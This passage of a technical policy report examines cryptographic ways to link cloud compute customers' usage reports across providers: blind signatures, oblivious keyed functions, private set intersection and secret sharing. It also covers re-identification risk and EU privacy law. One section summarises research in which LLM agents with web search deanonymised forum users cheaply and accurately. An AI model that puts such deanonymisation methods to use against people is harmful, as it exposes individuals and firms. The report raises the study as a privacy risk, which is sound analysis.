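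If the issuer had used the key 5, it would have returned 3 instead of 6, and A's second product would have been 6 instead of 2. In a group of realistic size, the issuer has no practical way to find a challenge and response that hide the switch. Another version adds a public input that both sides can see, which could be the pseudonym period.

The regulator can't check the codes in this way because, as Denis and colleagues point out, only someone with the private key can tell whether an output is valid for a given input. C could protect a large customer by inventing a random code for it, and the regulator would have to audit C's records to detect this.

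Anyone can check an RSA signature, so the regulator could recover a customer's registration number from the signature that the providers report. If X's number were 5 and its signature were 14, the regulator could cube 14 and get 5. Hashing the number before signing wouldn't help much, because the regulator could still run a dictionary attack. Denis and colleagues mention that hashing a message together with its blind signature gives an oblivious keyed function, provided that the same message always gets the same signature. This hides the number from the regulator but also prevents the regulator from checking the signature.

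A and B both learn that X's code is 8, so they could still compare their customer lists. To prevent this, they could leave the last step to the regulator. A would send the regulator its blinding exponent, 3, and the issuer would send it the 6. The regulator would then compute the 8, and A would never see it. But this makes it hard to find anyone who can safely check the issuer's proof. To check it, A would need the 6, which would let it compute the 8. The regulator would need the 18, and with the blinding exponent it could turn that into the hashed registration number and run a dictionary attack.

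### Published specifications and unfinished drafts

The Crypto Forum Research Group, part of the research counterpart to the internet's main standards body, produced the 2023 specifications for RSA blind signatures and oblivious keyed functions. Both are formally informational documents, not standards. Denis and colleagues list Apple's Private Relay and Google's VPN among the applications of RSA blind signatures.

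Privacy Pass, which lets visitors prove to websites that they have passed a check without identifying themselves, can use either technique. A compute scheme could reuse its cryptography but not its whole design, because Privacy Pass is meant to stop websites from linking a visitor's tokens.

Pseudonyms based on BBS signatures are less mature. Kalos and Bernstein's draft of 29 June 2026 expires at the end of December unless they renew it, and they still list the security discussion and one of the privacy proofs as unfinished. The worked examples, which programmers would use to test their software, give the customer's secret as "undefined". The draft also depends on two others, one for the basic signature (Looker, Kalos and colleagues (2026), in *The BBS Signature Scheme*) and one for signing blindly (Kalos and Bernstein (2026), in *Blind BBS Signatures*).

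Lecture slides by Tessaro also list BBS projects at the international standards body ISO and its European telecoms counterpart ETSI. W3C (2026), which sets standards for the web, published a draft on 7 April for using BBS in digital credentials. It is a Candidate Recommendation Draft, a late but not final stage. Progress may be slow for lack of dedicated editors, which W3C's *CCG Data Integrity 2026-01-16* (2026), the minutes of a working meeting, describes as a major obstacle.

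Neither computing time nor storage is likely to be an obstacle. The related proofs that Krenn and colleagues tested took milliseconds. An example proof in Kalos and Bernstein's draft takes 336 bytes and the tag another 48, so the tags and proofs for 100,000 reports would fit in about 40 megabytes. An oblivious request can be smaller, with 32 bytes in each direction and 64 for the issuer's proof.

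### Which route suits compute customers

| | One blind-signed code per quarter | Certified secret | Oblivious keyed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must cooperate? | The customer, every quarter | The customer, once with the issuer and then with each provider | Only the providers |
| What does the issuer see? | Which companies register each quarter | Which companies have a credential | How many requests each provider makes, and when |
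| Does the provider learn the pseudonym the regulator uses? | Yes | Yes, unless each provider has its own context | Yes, unless the regulator does the unblinding |
| Must all providers hold the same identifier? | No | No | Yes |

For American customers, the oblivious keyed function looks like the best choice. Its specification is finished, and providers can ask these customers for a tax number. The customers don't have to do anything else, so X can't avoid the scheme by failing to register.

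This method works less well for foreign companies that may give each provider a different number. A certified secret would suit them better, but the law would have to forbid providers from serving customers without one. Small customers would need credentials too. Some foreign companies may also object to registering with an issuer that the US government has chosen. Until the BBS drafts are finished, a regulator could use blind-signed codes, which need the same registration but give less protection against lending.

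The regulator could use different methods for different customers, but not for the same one. If A computed a pseudonym from X's tax number and C accepted a tag from X's credential, X would have two unrelated pseudonyms. The rules would therefore have to assign each company to one method, and every provider would have to apply them in the same way.

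## Private set intersection and private totals

An issuer either computes the pseudonyms described so far or certifies the secret behind them. Providers can also compare their customer lists without an issuer by using private set intersection, which Egan and Heim suggested in passing. The classic version uses secret exponents, as the oblivious keyed function does, but each provider has its own key.

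### Comparing two lists

A's customers are X and Y, and B's are X and Z. Suppose X's registration number hashes to 4, Y's to 8 and Z's to 13 in the modulo-23 group. A picks the secret exponent 3 and B picks 5.

1. A raises its hashes to the power 3 and sends B the results, 18 for X and 6 for Y.
2. B raises its hashes to the power 5 and sends A the results, 12 for X and 4 for Z.
3. Each provider raises the numbers it has received to its own exponent. B turns 18 and 6 into 3 and 2, and A turns 12 and 4 into 3 and 18.
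4. They compare the finished lists and find the 3 on both.

X ends up as 3 on both lists because the order of the exponents doesn't matter. Y and Z appear on one list each. In a group of realistic size, B can't work out whom the 6 represents, because a dictionary attack would require A's exponent.

Each provider learns how many customers the other has by counting the numbers it receives. The providers can hide these counts by padding their lists with random numbers to an agreed length. They should also shuffle their lists before sending them, as Culnane and colleagues recommend for census records, because a list in alphabetical order reveals something about every entry.

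If B returns A's finished numbers in order, A can see that the match is X. If B shuffles them first, A learns only that there is one match. But no protocol can reveal to A that its customer X is on B's list and also hide from A that B serves X. *Double Blind Comparisons* (2011), a paper on linking sensitive databases, makes the general point that if someone learns that your secret is the same as theirs, they know yours too.

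The match should therefore go to the regulator, which requires only a small change to step 3 of the protocol. Each provider sends the finished numbers it computes to the regulator instead of the other provider. A has computed B's finished list but never sees its own finished list, so it has nothing to compare. Each provider can also attach the amounts, encrypted so that only the regulator can read them. A attaches its encrypted 4,500 to the 18, and B forwards it with the 3. The regulator receives two reports under the code 3 and adds 4,500 and 3,500 to get 8,000.

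The 3 is in effect a pseudonym, computed with a key that A and B each know only half of. If they pick new exponents every month, X gets a new pseudonym every month.

### From two providers to forty

Comparing the lists of n providers pair by pair takes n(n − 1)/2 runs, which is 3 runs for 3 providers, 45 for 10 and 780 for 40. The regulator would also have to piece X together from separate matches between A and B, A and C, and B and C.

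Alternatively, every list can go round all the providers in a ring, with each provider applying its exponent. If C's exponent is 2, X's number becomes 4^(3 × 5 × 2), which is 9, whichever provider's list it started on. Y becomes 4 and Z becomes 2. The regulator then has one code for each company, as it would with an issuer. Each provider completes only one list, so it never sees two finished lists to compare. The ring needs as much traffic as pairwise exchanges, since 40 lists that each travel to 39 other providers make 1,560 transfers, the same as 780 exchanges in both directions. If one provider is offline, it also holds up all the others.

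Cryptographers have designed faster protocols for many parties, but most of these protocols find only entries that are on every list. In *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (2025), the parties also form a ring and exchange data only with their neighbours. Fifteen parties with 4,096 entries each found their common entries in under a second and sent about 8 megabytes. Such a protocol would find X if A, B and C were the only providers, but it would miss X if a fourth provider joined that X didn't use.

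### Entries on at least a few lists

An "over-threshold" protocol finds entries that are on at least t of the lists. *Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses one to find internet addresses that contact several institutions within an hour, a common sign of an attack. The method depends on Adi Shamir's 1979 invention, secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that are useless until somebody has enough of them.

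For t = 2, the pieces are points on a straight line. Providers 1, 2 and 3 share a key that the regulator lacks, and use it to compute a slope from each customer's registration number. The slopes might be 7 for X, 5 for Y and 9 for Z. Each provider multiplies a customer's slope by its own number, modulo 23, and sends the result to the regulator.

| Customer | From A (1) | From B (2) | From C (3) |
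|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Y | 5 | – | – |
| Z | – | 18 | 4 |

The regulator gets the numbers without the customers' names and checks which numbers lie on the same line through zero. A's 7 and B's 14 do, because 14 is twice 7. A's 5 would match a 10 from B, but B has no 10. B's 18 and C's 4 also lie on one line, because 3 × 18 and 2 × 4 are both 8 modulo 23. The regulator has found one customer on three lists and another on two. For t = 3, the providers use a curve determined by two points, so the regulator needs a third point to recognise a match.

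With 40 providers and 5,000 customers each, the regulator would have to test 19.5 billion pairs. Arpaci and colleagues avoid most of these tests by having each participant put its numbers in a table, at positions computed from the entries with the common key. The same customer gets the same position in every participant's table, so the regulator only has to compare numbers in the same position. Random numbers fill the empty positions. Sometimes two customers are assigned the same position and only one can be kept, so each participant fills 20 tables with different arrangements. The chance of missing a given match in all of them is below one in a trillion. For the 40 providers, this method reduces the number of tests to about 156 million.

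For compute, however, the regulator needs to count a customer's accelerators, not the lists it appears on. At t = 3, the regulator would miss a company with 6,000 accelerators at each of two providers. At t = 2, it would catch that company but also Z, which has only 3,000 in total. At t = 2 it would also learn as much as it would from keyed pseudonyms reported without amounts, since a code on only one list gives it nothing to link. It would have to ask the providers for the amounts, and A could infer from the request that X rents elsewhere.

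*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Yang, You and colleagues, 2025) presents two other protocols of this type. The faster one preserves privacy as long as no more than t − 2 participants pool what they know, so at t = 2 no participants can do so. The slower one has no such limit, but in both, the party that receives the result must have its own list. A provider would therefore have to receive the result, and it would learn where else its customers rent.

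### Counts and sums

Sometimes two parties need only a statistic about their common entries. For example, Google wants to know how much the people who saw an advertisement later spent in the advertiser's shop. Google knows who saw the advertisement and the shop knows who bought what, but neither wants to hand over its list. *On Deploying Secure Computing* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues) describes the protocol that Google has used for several years to calculate this amount.

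The protocol combines the two secret exponents with additively homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone add encrypted numbers without being able to read them. One way to do this is to put the amounts in exponents, so that multiplying the encrypted numbers adds the amounts, as in 4^2 × 4^3 = 4^5. If A and B ran the protocol, B would attach an encrypted amount to each of its customers. B would shuffle A's finished numbers before returning them, so that A could find the matches without learning which of its own customers they were. A would add up the encrypted amounts of the matching customers and send the total to B, which would decrypt it.

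A and B would learn that they have one customer in common, and B would also learn that this customer rents 3,500 accelerators from it. Only X rents 3,500 from B, so B would know that X is a customer of A.

The public version of Google's *Private Join and Compute* comes with a warning that a total can reveal information about who is on the other list. In its example, one party has the amounts 10, 30, 5 and 35 for four people, and learns that two of them are on the other list with a total of 40. Only two of the six possible pairs add up to 40, so the party can rule out the other four pairs. Google suggests removing unusually large values, withholding the result when there are too few matches, or adding random noise. The public version doesn't do the last two automatically.

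Even if only the regulator got the results, it couldn't tell from them whether any customer had more than 10,000 accelerators. By adding both providers' totals for their shared customers, it would learn that A and B share one customer with 8,000 accelerators, A and C share one with 7,500, and B and C share two with a combined 9,500. But it wouldn't know whether the customer A shares with B is the same company as the one A shares with C.

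Such figures could still be useful before a government decides whether to build a linking scheme. A count of shared customers and their combined compute use would test Egan and Heim's guess that few customers split their work across clouds. These totals wouldn't identify anybody, as long as there were enough matches.

### Revealing only customers above the threshold

Ideally, the regulator would learn about X and nothing about Y or Z. Two servers run by independent organisations can achieve this if each provider splits its reports into random shares.

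To report 4,500 accelerators, A picks a random five-digit number, say 71,208, and sends it to the first server. It sends 33,292 to the second server, because the two shares add up to 104,500 and everyone keeps only the last five digits, 04,500. Each share on its own is a random number, so neither server can work out A's count from the share it receives.

| Provider | Accelerators for X | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
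|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,500 | 71,208 | 33,292 |
| B | 3,500 | 15,940 | 87,560 |
| C | 3,000 | 48,377 | 54,623 |
| Total, last five digits | 11,000 | 35,525 | 75,475 |

Each server adds up its own column. The two totals add up to 111,000, or 11,000 without the first digit, but the servers don't have to reveal their totals to each other. They only need to find out whether the combined total exceeds 10,000. *Double Blind Comparisons* describes a similar problem that Andrew Yao posed in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without saying how much they have. Cryptographers have since found many ways to make such comparisons. The servers can use one for each customer and give the regulator only the customers above the threshold.

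The servers also need a way to match shares that belong to the same customer. The providers could attach the codes from the ring to the shares. This would reveal to the servers that code 9 has three reports, code 2 has two and code 4 has one, but not the amounts.

The providers could also hide the number of reports by using a fixed list of every possible customer. Each provider would send a share for every company on the list, using shares of zero for companies it doesn't serve. Arpaci and colleagues describe an earlier scheme by Ma and others that works in roughly this way, though it counts lists instead of adding amounts. They rejected it for internet addresses because there are too many possible addresses, but there are far fewer companies. With 3.1 million active LEIs and eight bytes per share, each provider would send each server about 25 megabytes. The servers would have to make 3.1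 million comparisons, which is much more work.

LEIs are public, so reporting that entry 1,204,377 is above the threshold would identify the company. If the regulator isn't supposed to learn the name at this stage, the servers must secretly shuffle the list first.

In return, the servers can carry totals from one month to the next. They could add January's shares to December's and catch X's 60-day project, which quarterly pseudonyms would hide. The regulator would not receive a code it could use to follow X.

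The versions compare as follows for the three customers. The regulator sees codes or positions at most, except where the list itself is public.

| Version | What the regulator learns | Does it find X? |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from the ring, with amounts | 4,500, 3,500 and 3,000 for X; 6,000 for Y; 2,000 and 1,000 for Z | Yes |
| Entries on every list | One customer rents from all three providers | Yes, but not how much it rents |
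| Entries on at least two lists | One customer rents from A, B and C, another from B and C | Yes, but not how much it rents |
| Number of matches | A and B have one, A and C have one, B and C have two | No |
| Sum over matches | 8,000 for A and B, 7,500 for A and C, 9,500 for B and C | No |
| Totals above the threshold | One customer has more than 10,000 | Yes |

The last version reveals the least and still answers the question, but the regulator can't easily check the answer. If C has recorded a different registration number for X, X's total will be 8,000 and the regulator will see nothing. With the first version, an official might notice a customer with 8,000 and another with 3,000, and ask whether they are related.

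### Is computing time an obstacle?

Recent protocols can handle lists much longer than a provider's list of accelerator customers is likely to be.

| Protocol | What it finds | Lists | Entries per list | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ion and colleagues, as deployed | Number of matches and their sum | 2 | 100,000 | 74 seconds |
| Yang and colleagues, faster version | Entries on at least 5 lists | 10 | 65,536 | 45 seconds |
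| Yang and colleagues, safer version | Entries on at least 5 lists | 10 | 65,536 | 15 minutes |
| Arpaci and colleagues | Entries on at least 3 lists | 40 | Up to 220,011 | 7 minutes |

These times come from different machines, so they don't show which protocol is fastest. Yang and colleagues ran all the participants on one server with no limit on network speed. But the last row is based on real data. Arpaci and colleagues took a week of connection logs from 54 Canadian institutions, which currently send them to their network operator unencrypted, and ran the matching step for each hour. The 7 minutes cover only the collector's work, on an 80-core server, for the slowest hour, when 40 institutions took part. The average was under 3 minutes.

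Data volumes are also manageable. The ring protocol, which finds entries that appear on every list, needed 126 megabytes of data for 15 parties with 65,536 entries each, and about 2.1 gigabytes with a million entries each.

Ion and colleagues put the cost of a run with 100,000 entries on each side at 0.084 US cents, so running all 780 pairs among 40 providers once would cost about 66 cents. Google typically made around 1,000 runs a day with each partner, more than the 40 providers would need in a month.

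Approximate matching takes more data and time. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) treats two entries as the same if they are close enough, for example if each of eight numbers differs by at most 16. With 4,096 entries on each side, this took 112 megabytes and between 2 and 15 seconds, depending on the network. When the allowed difference rose to 1,024, it took 4.2 gigabytes, which is still practical for a monthly report. To match misspelled names, the providers would first have to turn names into numbers that are close when the spellings are similar. They would also have to choose a cutoff that determines whether names like Tarvik and Tarvin match.

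Cost therefore shouldn't decide the matter for lists of a few thousand companies. Ion and colleagues stress that a protocol between companies has to be simple, because lawyers, managers and engineers on both sides must understand it before anyone approves it. Partly for this reason, Google kept its method based on secret exponents after comparing it with newer ones. Ion and colleagues also assume that both parties already use the same identifiers. They treat finding shared identifiers as a separate problem, which is probably the larger one for compute customers.

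### Trials against financial crime

Banks have a similar reason to combine their records. A money launderer can move funds through accounts at several banks in amounts that look ordinary to each bank. *Project Aurora*, completed in 2023 by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, tested how much better banks could detect this together than alone.

The project used artificial data covering more than 155,000 accounts at 29 financial institutions in six countries, according to BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The researchers planted laundering schemes in the data, including some that split payments to stay below reporting thresholds, much as Company X splits its rentals. They then compared what software could detect using records from one institution, one country or all six countries.

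| Method | Records available | Launderers detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | One institution | Up to 25% |
| Best machine-learning model | All countries, unprotected | About 80% |
| Best machine-learning model | One country, with privacy protection | About 60% |
| Best machine-learning model | All countries, with privacy protection | About 75% |

The hub's headline result, that sharing data with privacy protection can catch three times as many launderers, comes from comparing machine learning on joined records with fixed rules on separate ones. Much of the improvement is due to better software, because machine learning on one institution's records already caught more than twice as many launderers as the rules did. Privacy protection lowered performance by around five percentage points.

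Aurora didn't test private set intersection, which the hub left for later work. The researchers first tried to encrypt all the data homomorphically, but the encrypted records were too large for their machines, so they encrypted only the identifying details and added noise to the transaction data. The artificial records had no gaps and used the same format everywhere, so the trial couldn't show how well matching works when identifiers are missing or inconsistent.

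In July 2025 the BIS Innovation Hub announced a second phase that aims to run trials in real conditions. It asked for case studies of privacy technology in use and planned a workshop in Stockholm that October.

The payments network Swift ran experiments with 13 financial institutions. Swift (2025) reported that the institutions could check intelligence on suspicious accounts with each other in real time. This is closer to matching customer lists, but Swift didn't name the technique. In a separate test on ten million artificial transactions, a jointly trained model was twice as good at finding known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. Swift planned to use real transactions next.

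These trials support joining records in general more than they support any particular protocol. Google's advertising measurements and the Canadian network logs are better evidence that private matching works on real data.

### Invented entries

A provider can list a company that isn't its customer. If B wants to know whether Y rents from A, it can take Y's registration number from a public register, add the number to its own list and check for a match. Google warns that its software doesn't check whether entries are real, and recommends considering who has a reason to lie and auditing the code that each party runs. Arpaci and colleagues note that even protocols designed for participants who break the rules can't stop them from substituting false inputs.

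Sending the results only to the regulator removes most of the temptation to lie, because B learns nothing from its false entry. But B could still make trouble for Y by reporting 5,000 invented accelerators. Y would then appear to have 11,000, and the regulator would investigate.

Cryptographers have proposed "authorised" versions of private set intersection, in which every entry must carry a signature from a body that has checked it. In a compute scheme, the customer could instead confirm its own entry with a BBS proof, so that B couldn't invent one for Y. But a signature doesn't help when B leaves out a real customer to protect it. The regulator would have to compare B's list with B's invoices to detect that.

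### Repeated runs

Repeating the protocol may reveal information even if a single result is harmless. Say A and B count their common customers every month. In January A gains one customer and loses none, B's list stays the same, and the count rises from one to two. A now knows that its new customer also rents from B. A could also check whether a particular customer rents from B by leaving that customer out and seeing whether the count falls.

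Arpaci and colleagues include the run number in their calculations, so an entry's codes from different runs look unrelated. This prevents the collector from following one entry over time, but it doesn't hide a change in the result. Ion and colleagues suggest adding noise to results that need more protection. If the count could be off by three either way, a rise of one would mean little. The parties would also have to limit the number of runs, because the noise averages out over enough repeated queries.

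Noise is much less suitable for enforcing a threshold. An error of 1,500 accelerators could hide X, or wrongly put a company with 9,000 above the limit. For enforcement, it is better to give exact results to the regulator alone, on a fixed schedule that no provider can change.

### No record for later inquiries

Because each run uses new exponents, its codes are useless afterwards. If an informant reports in June that a company split its rentals in January, the regulator can't look up the company in the January codes. With keyed pseudonyms, the regulator could ask the issuer to compute the company's January code, if the issuer still had the key.

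Yang and colleagues argue that full anonymity is a mistake when participants have to answer for their data, as banks do in money-laundering cases, so their protocols show which parties hold each match. The collector in Arpaci and colleagues' design also gets this information. If the regulator stored this information for X, it could still ask A, B or C about the match months later. Storing it wouldn't help with a customer the protocol missed, because there would be no match to ask about.

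For those cases, the law could require providers to keep their lists and exponents for a few years, so that a court could order them to repeat an old run. At the time of the original run, providers should also hash each list together with a long random number and send the regulator the result, so that they couldn't change the list later without being detected. But anyone who stole the stored exponents from all the providers could use a dictionary attack to turn the regulator's old codes back into registration numbers.

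## What a joined record gives away

The regulator's joined record may be enough to work out who Company X is, even if nobody steals a key or an exponent and every code stays unreadable. The record contains three amounts for X and whatever else the providers report about the rentals.

### How few facts it takes

Bits are the usual measure of such clues, and each bit halves the number of candidates. If 200 companies rent enough computing power to appear in the reports, identifying one takes log2(200), or about 7.6 bits.

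Suppose each report gives the chip type, the region and the month the rental started. With four chip types, eight regions and 12 months, there are 4 × 8 × 12 = 384 combinations, or about 8.6 bits of information if customers are spread evenly across them. That is more than the 7.6 bits needed to single out one of 200 customers, but some customers will still share a combination by chance. The probability that none of the other 199 shares a given customer's combination is (383/384)^199, or about 60%. Around 120 of the 200 customers would therefore be unique even without the amounts.

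Real customers are spread unevenly. If 70% used the newest chip and half rented in the same region, the combinations would provide only about 7.3 bits of identifying information on average. A customer with the popular chip in the popular region would share its combination with about six others, while one with a rare chip in a rare region would have a unique combination about nine times out of ten.

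### Three harmless reports

The regulator could ask for less detail by dropping the chip type and replacing the starting month with the quarter. Only 32 combinations would then remain, so about six of the 200 customers would fit each one. That would protect customers fairly well if each code appeared on a single report, but linking puts three reports under X's code.

X's name, as before, is Tarvik. An official compares its reports with press releases from the past year.

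| Report | Region | Started in | Companies that announced something similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 4,500 accelerators | Northern Europe | First quarter | Tarvik and five others |
| B, 3,500 accelerators | US Midwest | Second quarter | Tarvik and six others |
| C, 3,000 accelerators | Persian Gulf | Third quarter | Tarvik and four others |

Tarvik is the only company on all three lists. Each report has 32 possible values, so three linked reports have 32,768 possible combinations, or 15 bits. If customers chose their regions and quarters independently, the chance that any of the other 199 companies matched all three reports would be about 0.6%.

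The official gets the name from announcements, which are plentiful. AI developers publicise large clusters to impress investors and recruits, cloud providers do it to win customers, and local governments do it to take credit for the investment. A company that announces nothing is harder to name, even if its record is unique, but each company the official recognises leaves fewer to tell apart. Once 150 of the 200 have names, distinguishing the other 50 takes only 5.6 bits. If codes are permanent, a single match also lets the official identify X in all its later reports, much as SIFMA feared for investors.

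### Language models as investigators

The tedium of reading 200 companies' press releases used to offer some protection. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this kind of work language models can do in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They selected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links, and then an AI agent with web search tried to identify the person. The agent got 226 right (67%) and 25 wrong, and gave no name for nearly all the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

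People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say their profiles are much easier to identify than most. They also tested their agent on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. The agent seems to have identified nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it named two others wrongly. Nobody could fully verify those results, because there was no answer key.

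Another test tried to match LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. At 90% precision, the best method found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000, so being one of only 200 candidates won't give much protection. In a test on people who discuss films on Reddit, the amount of overlap between profiles mattered far more than the number of candidates. The method matched 3% of users whose two profiles had one film in common, but 48% of those with ten or more. Linking compute reports has a similar effect, because it puts more rentals under each code for somebody to compare with the news.

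These results apply only partly to companies. Forum posts contain many details about the writer's job, home town and opinions, while a usage record contains a few numbers. Most of the tests also included a correct match, whereas a company may have published nothing about its rentals. Older research on structured data is more comparable. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile phone records. A rental also has a place and a time, but a region and a month are much less precise than a phone mast and an hour. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on cloud usage records.

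Searching for the customers' names is still cheap, because an agent can read planning applications, power contracts and job adverts as easily as forum posts. Trying to name all 200 customers would cost $800 at $4 each, and models have improved since Lermen and colleagues ran their tests.

### Who could profit from the record

The regulator learns much more than whether X has passed 10,000 accelerators. A training run typically uses a large block of accelerators steadily until it ends, so monthly amounts can show when X starts and finishes training. An official who sees that X used 11,000 accelerators over 60 days can calculate that its next model took at most 5.7 × 10^25 operations, a figure developers often keep secret. The record also shows which suppliers X prefers and when it moves work from one to another. An official who recognised X could trade shares on this knowledge or take it to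 a new employer.

A provider could use the record when negotiating prices. If B learned that X also rents from A and C, it might offer a discount to win that business. The absence of a match is also commercially useful, because B might raise the price if it learned that X rents from nobody else and so would have trouble leaving quickly. If A, B and C all knew that they shared X, they could agree not to undercut one another, which is the sort of conduct antitrust law exists to prevent.

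The worst case is a provider that also builds AI models, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do. Suppose B is such a company and learns that X's total went from 8,000 accelerators to 11,000 in September. B might guess that X is about to train a large model and release its own model sooner, or it might delay renting X more chips. B already sees what X does on B's machines, a risk X accepted when it signed the contract, but X never agreed to let B see its rentals from A and C.

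### Pseudonyms in EU law

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects information about identifiable people but not about companies as such. Some compute customers are individuals, though, and a provider may also have to report a code for a company's beneficial owner. American providers have data centres and customers in Europe, so the law matters even for a scheme run from Washington.

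In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, held that pseudonymised data remains personal data if additional information could connect it to an individual (SCL, *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, 2025).

The EU's highest court loosened this in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte under pseudonyms, and several of the people complained that nobody had told them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a press release on the ruling, explains that pseudonymised data is not always personal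 data for everyone. If pseudonyms effectively prevent a recipient from identifying the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) quotes part of the court's reasoning, which is that the legal test depends on the means of identification somebody is reasonably likely to use, and would be pointless if pseudonymised data always counted as personal.

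The Single Resolution Board still had to inform people, because that duty arose when it collected their comments, and it knew who they were then. By the same logic, a cloud provider would have to tell an individual customer about coded reports to a regulator, even if the regulator couldn't identify anyone.

A regulator would probably have a way to identify the customer. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, apply the judgment in detail. If the law lets somebody obtain the missing information, the board considers them reasonably likely to do so. A regulator that can order a provider to name a customer would therefore hold personal data whenever that customer is a person, even if the cryptography is strong.

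The draft also gives an example resembling a linking scheme. Several websites send an advertising firm their visitors' browsing records under a common pseudonym, without names or email addresses. The firm joins the records and decides which adverts each visitor sees. The EDPB considers that the firm has identified the visitors, because it can tell them apart and treat them differently. A compute regulator does much the same when it picks out one code for closer attention.

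Two more points in the draft affect how a scheme should store its records:

- If a file mixes personal and anonymous data and nobody handles the two separately, the law applies to the whole file. A few individual customers could bring thousands of company records under the GDPR, so the regulator should keep individuals in a separate file.
- A contractor that processes data on somebody else's behalf has to judge it from that party's point of view. An issuer working on a provider's instructions couldn't call the data anonymous merely because it never sees a name.

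Information about a company can also count as personal data when someone uses it to evaluate or influence a particular person. X's totals would normally be company data, but they could become personal data if someone used them to investigate X's founder.

None of this is quite settled. The public could comment on the draft anonymisation guidelines until 30 October 2026, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The board's separate pseudonymisation guidelines were still a consultation version in February, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026), and no final version seems to have followed.

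In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed narrowing the legal definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The data protection authorities objected, partly because the Commission would have gained the power to decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The member states then dropped the new definition. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (April 2026) instead suggests a new article that would put the "reasonably likely" test into the body of the law and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonyms work.

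The member states agreed on their final position in October. It keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonyms and on when a person is identifiable (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Negotiations couldn't begin until the European Parliament had agreed on its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). For now, the existing definition applies, as the court has interpreted it.

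### Trade secrets need other rules

For most compute customers, trade secret law is more relevant than the GDPR. X's training schedule isn't about any particular person, but a competitor would pay for it. In both the EU and the United States, trade secret law covers information that has commercial value because it is secret and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

Privacy techniques mainly aim to remove names, which protects trade secrets less well than it protects personal privacy. A rival may profit from knowing that somebody has just rented 11,000 accelerators for a new training run, even if it can only guess who. A trade secret also loses its value once it is disclosed, and a fine doesn't restore that value. A compute law would therefore need its own confidentiality rules, which should exempt the reports from public records requests, forbid officials to use them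 for unrelated purposes such as tax or procurement, and punish leaks. These rules could build on US law, which already makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation and exempts confidential commercial information from freedom-of-information requests.

Legal rules work best when there is less to leak. A regulator can collect less in several ways, but each makes it harder to catch X.

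### Leaving out fields

The regulator could do without the chip type if providers converted their chips into total processing performance, the unit in the Commerce Department's rule. They should round the result, because an exact total can hint at the chip type. For example, 71,100,000 is 4,500 times 15,800, the figure for one Nvidia H100, which suggests 4,500 of those chips.

Dropping the region removes up to three bits, but the regulator then can't tell whether the chips are in a country that a particular rule covers. It also becomes harder to spot a reseller's chips that appear in two reports.

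The joined record has to keep the rental dates, because if customer X rented 4,500 accelerators from provider A in January and 3,500 from provider B in March, it may never have had 8,000 at once.

The providers' names are an easily overlooked clue to X's identity. There are 9,880 ways to choose three providers out of 40, and few companies will have chosen the same three as X. A separate office could remove the names before passing on the reports, and forward any questions to the providers. But it would know which provider had sent each report, so it would be one more party to trust.

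### Reporting in bands

Providers could also report a range instead of an exact number of accelerators. The regulator would then lose the exact total of 11,000, but it only needs to know that X has more than 10,000. It can still establish that if the ranges are narrow enough.

| Width of band | A reports | B reports | C reports | X's possible total | More than 10,000 for certain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
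| Exact | 4,500 | 3,500 | 3,000 | 11,000 | Yes |
| 500 | 4,500–4,999 | 3,500–3,999 | 3,000–3,499 | 11,000–12,497 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 4,000–4,999 | 3,000–3,999 | 3,000–3,999 | 10,000–12,997 | No, by one accelerator |
| 2,000 | 4,000–5,999 | 2,000–3,999 | 2,000–3,999 | 8,000–13,997 | No |
| 5,000 | 1–4,999 | 1–4,999 | 1–4,999 | 3–14,997 | No |

Bands of 500 work here only because all three of X's figures are at the bottom of a band. If X rented 4,400, 3,450 and 3,150 accelerators, the total would still be 11,000, but the bands would start at 4,000, 3,000 and 3,000, and the regulator couldn't rule out a total of exactly 10,000. The bottom of each band can be below the true figure by up to one accelerator less than the band's width. To be sure of catching a customer with 11,000 accelerators at three providers, the regulator would need bands no wider than 334. With ten providers, the limit would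 be 100.

The regulator could instead investigate everyone who might have more than 10,000. With bands of 2,000, that would include X but also a company with 2,000 accelerators at each of three providers, or 6,000 in total. With bands of 5,000, a company that rented a single accelerator from each provider would look exactly like X.

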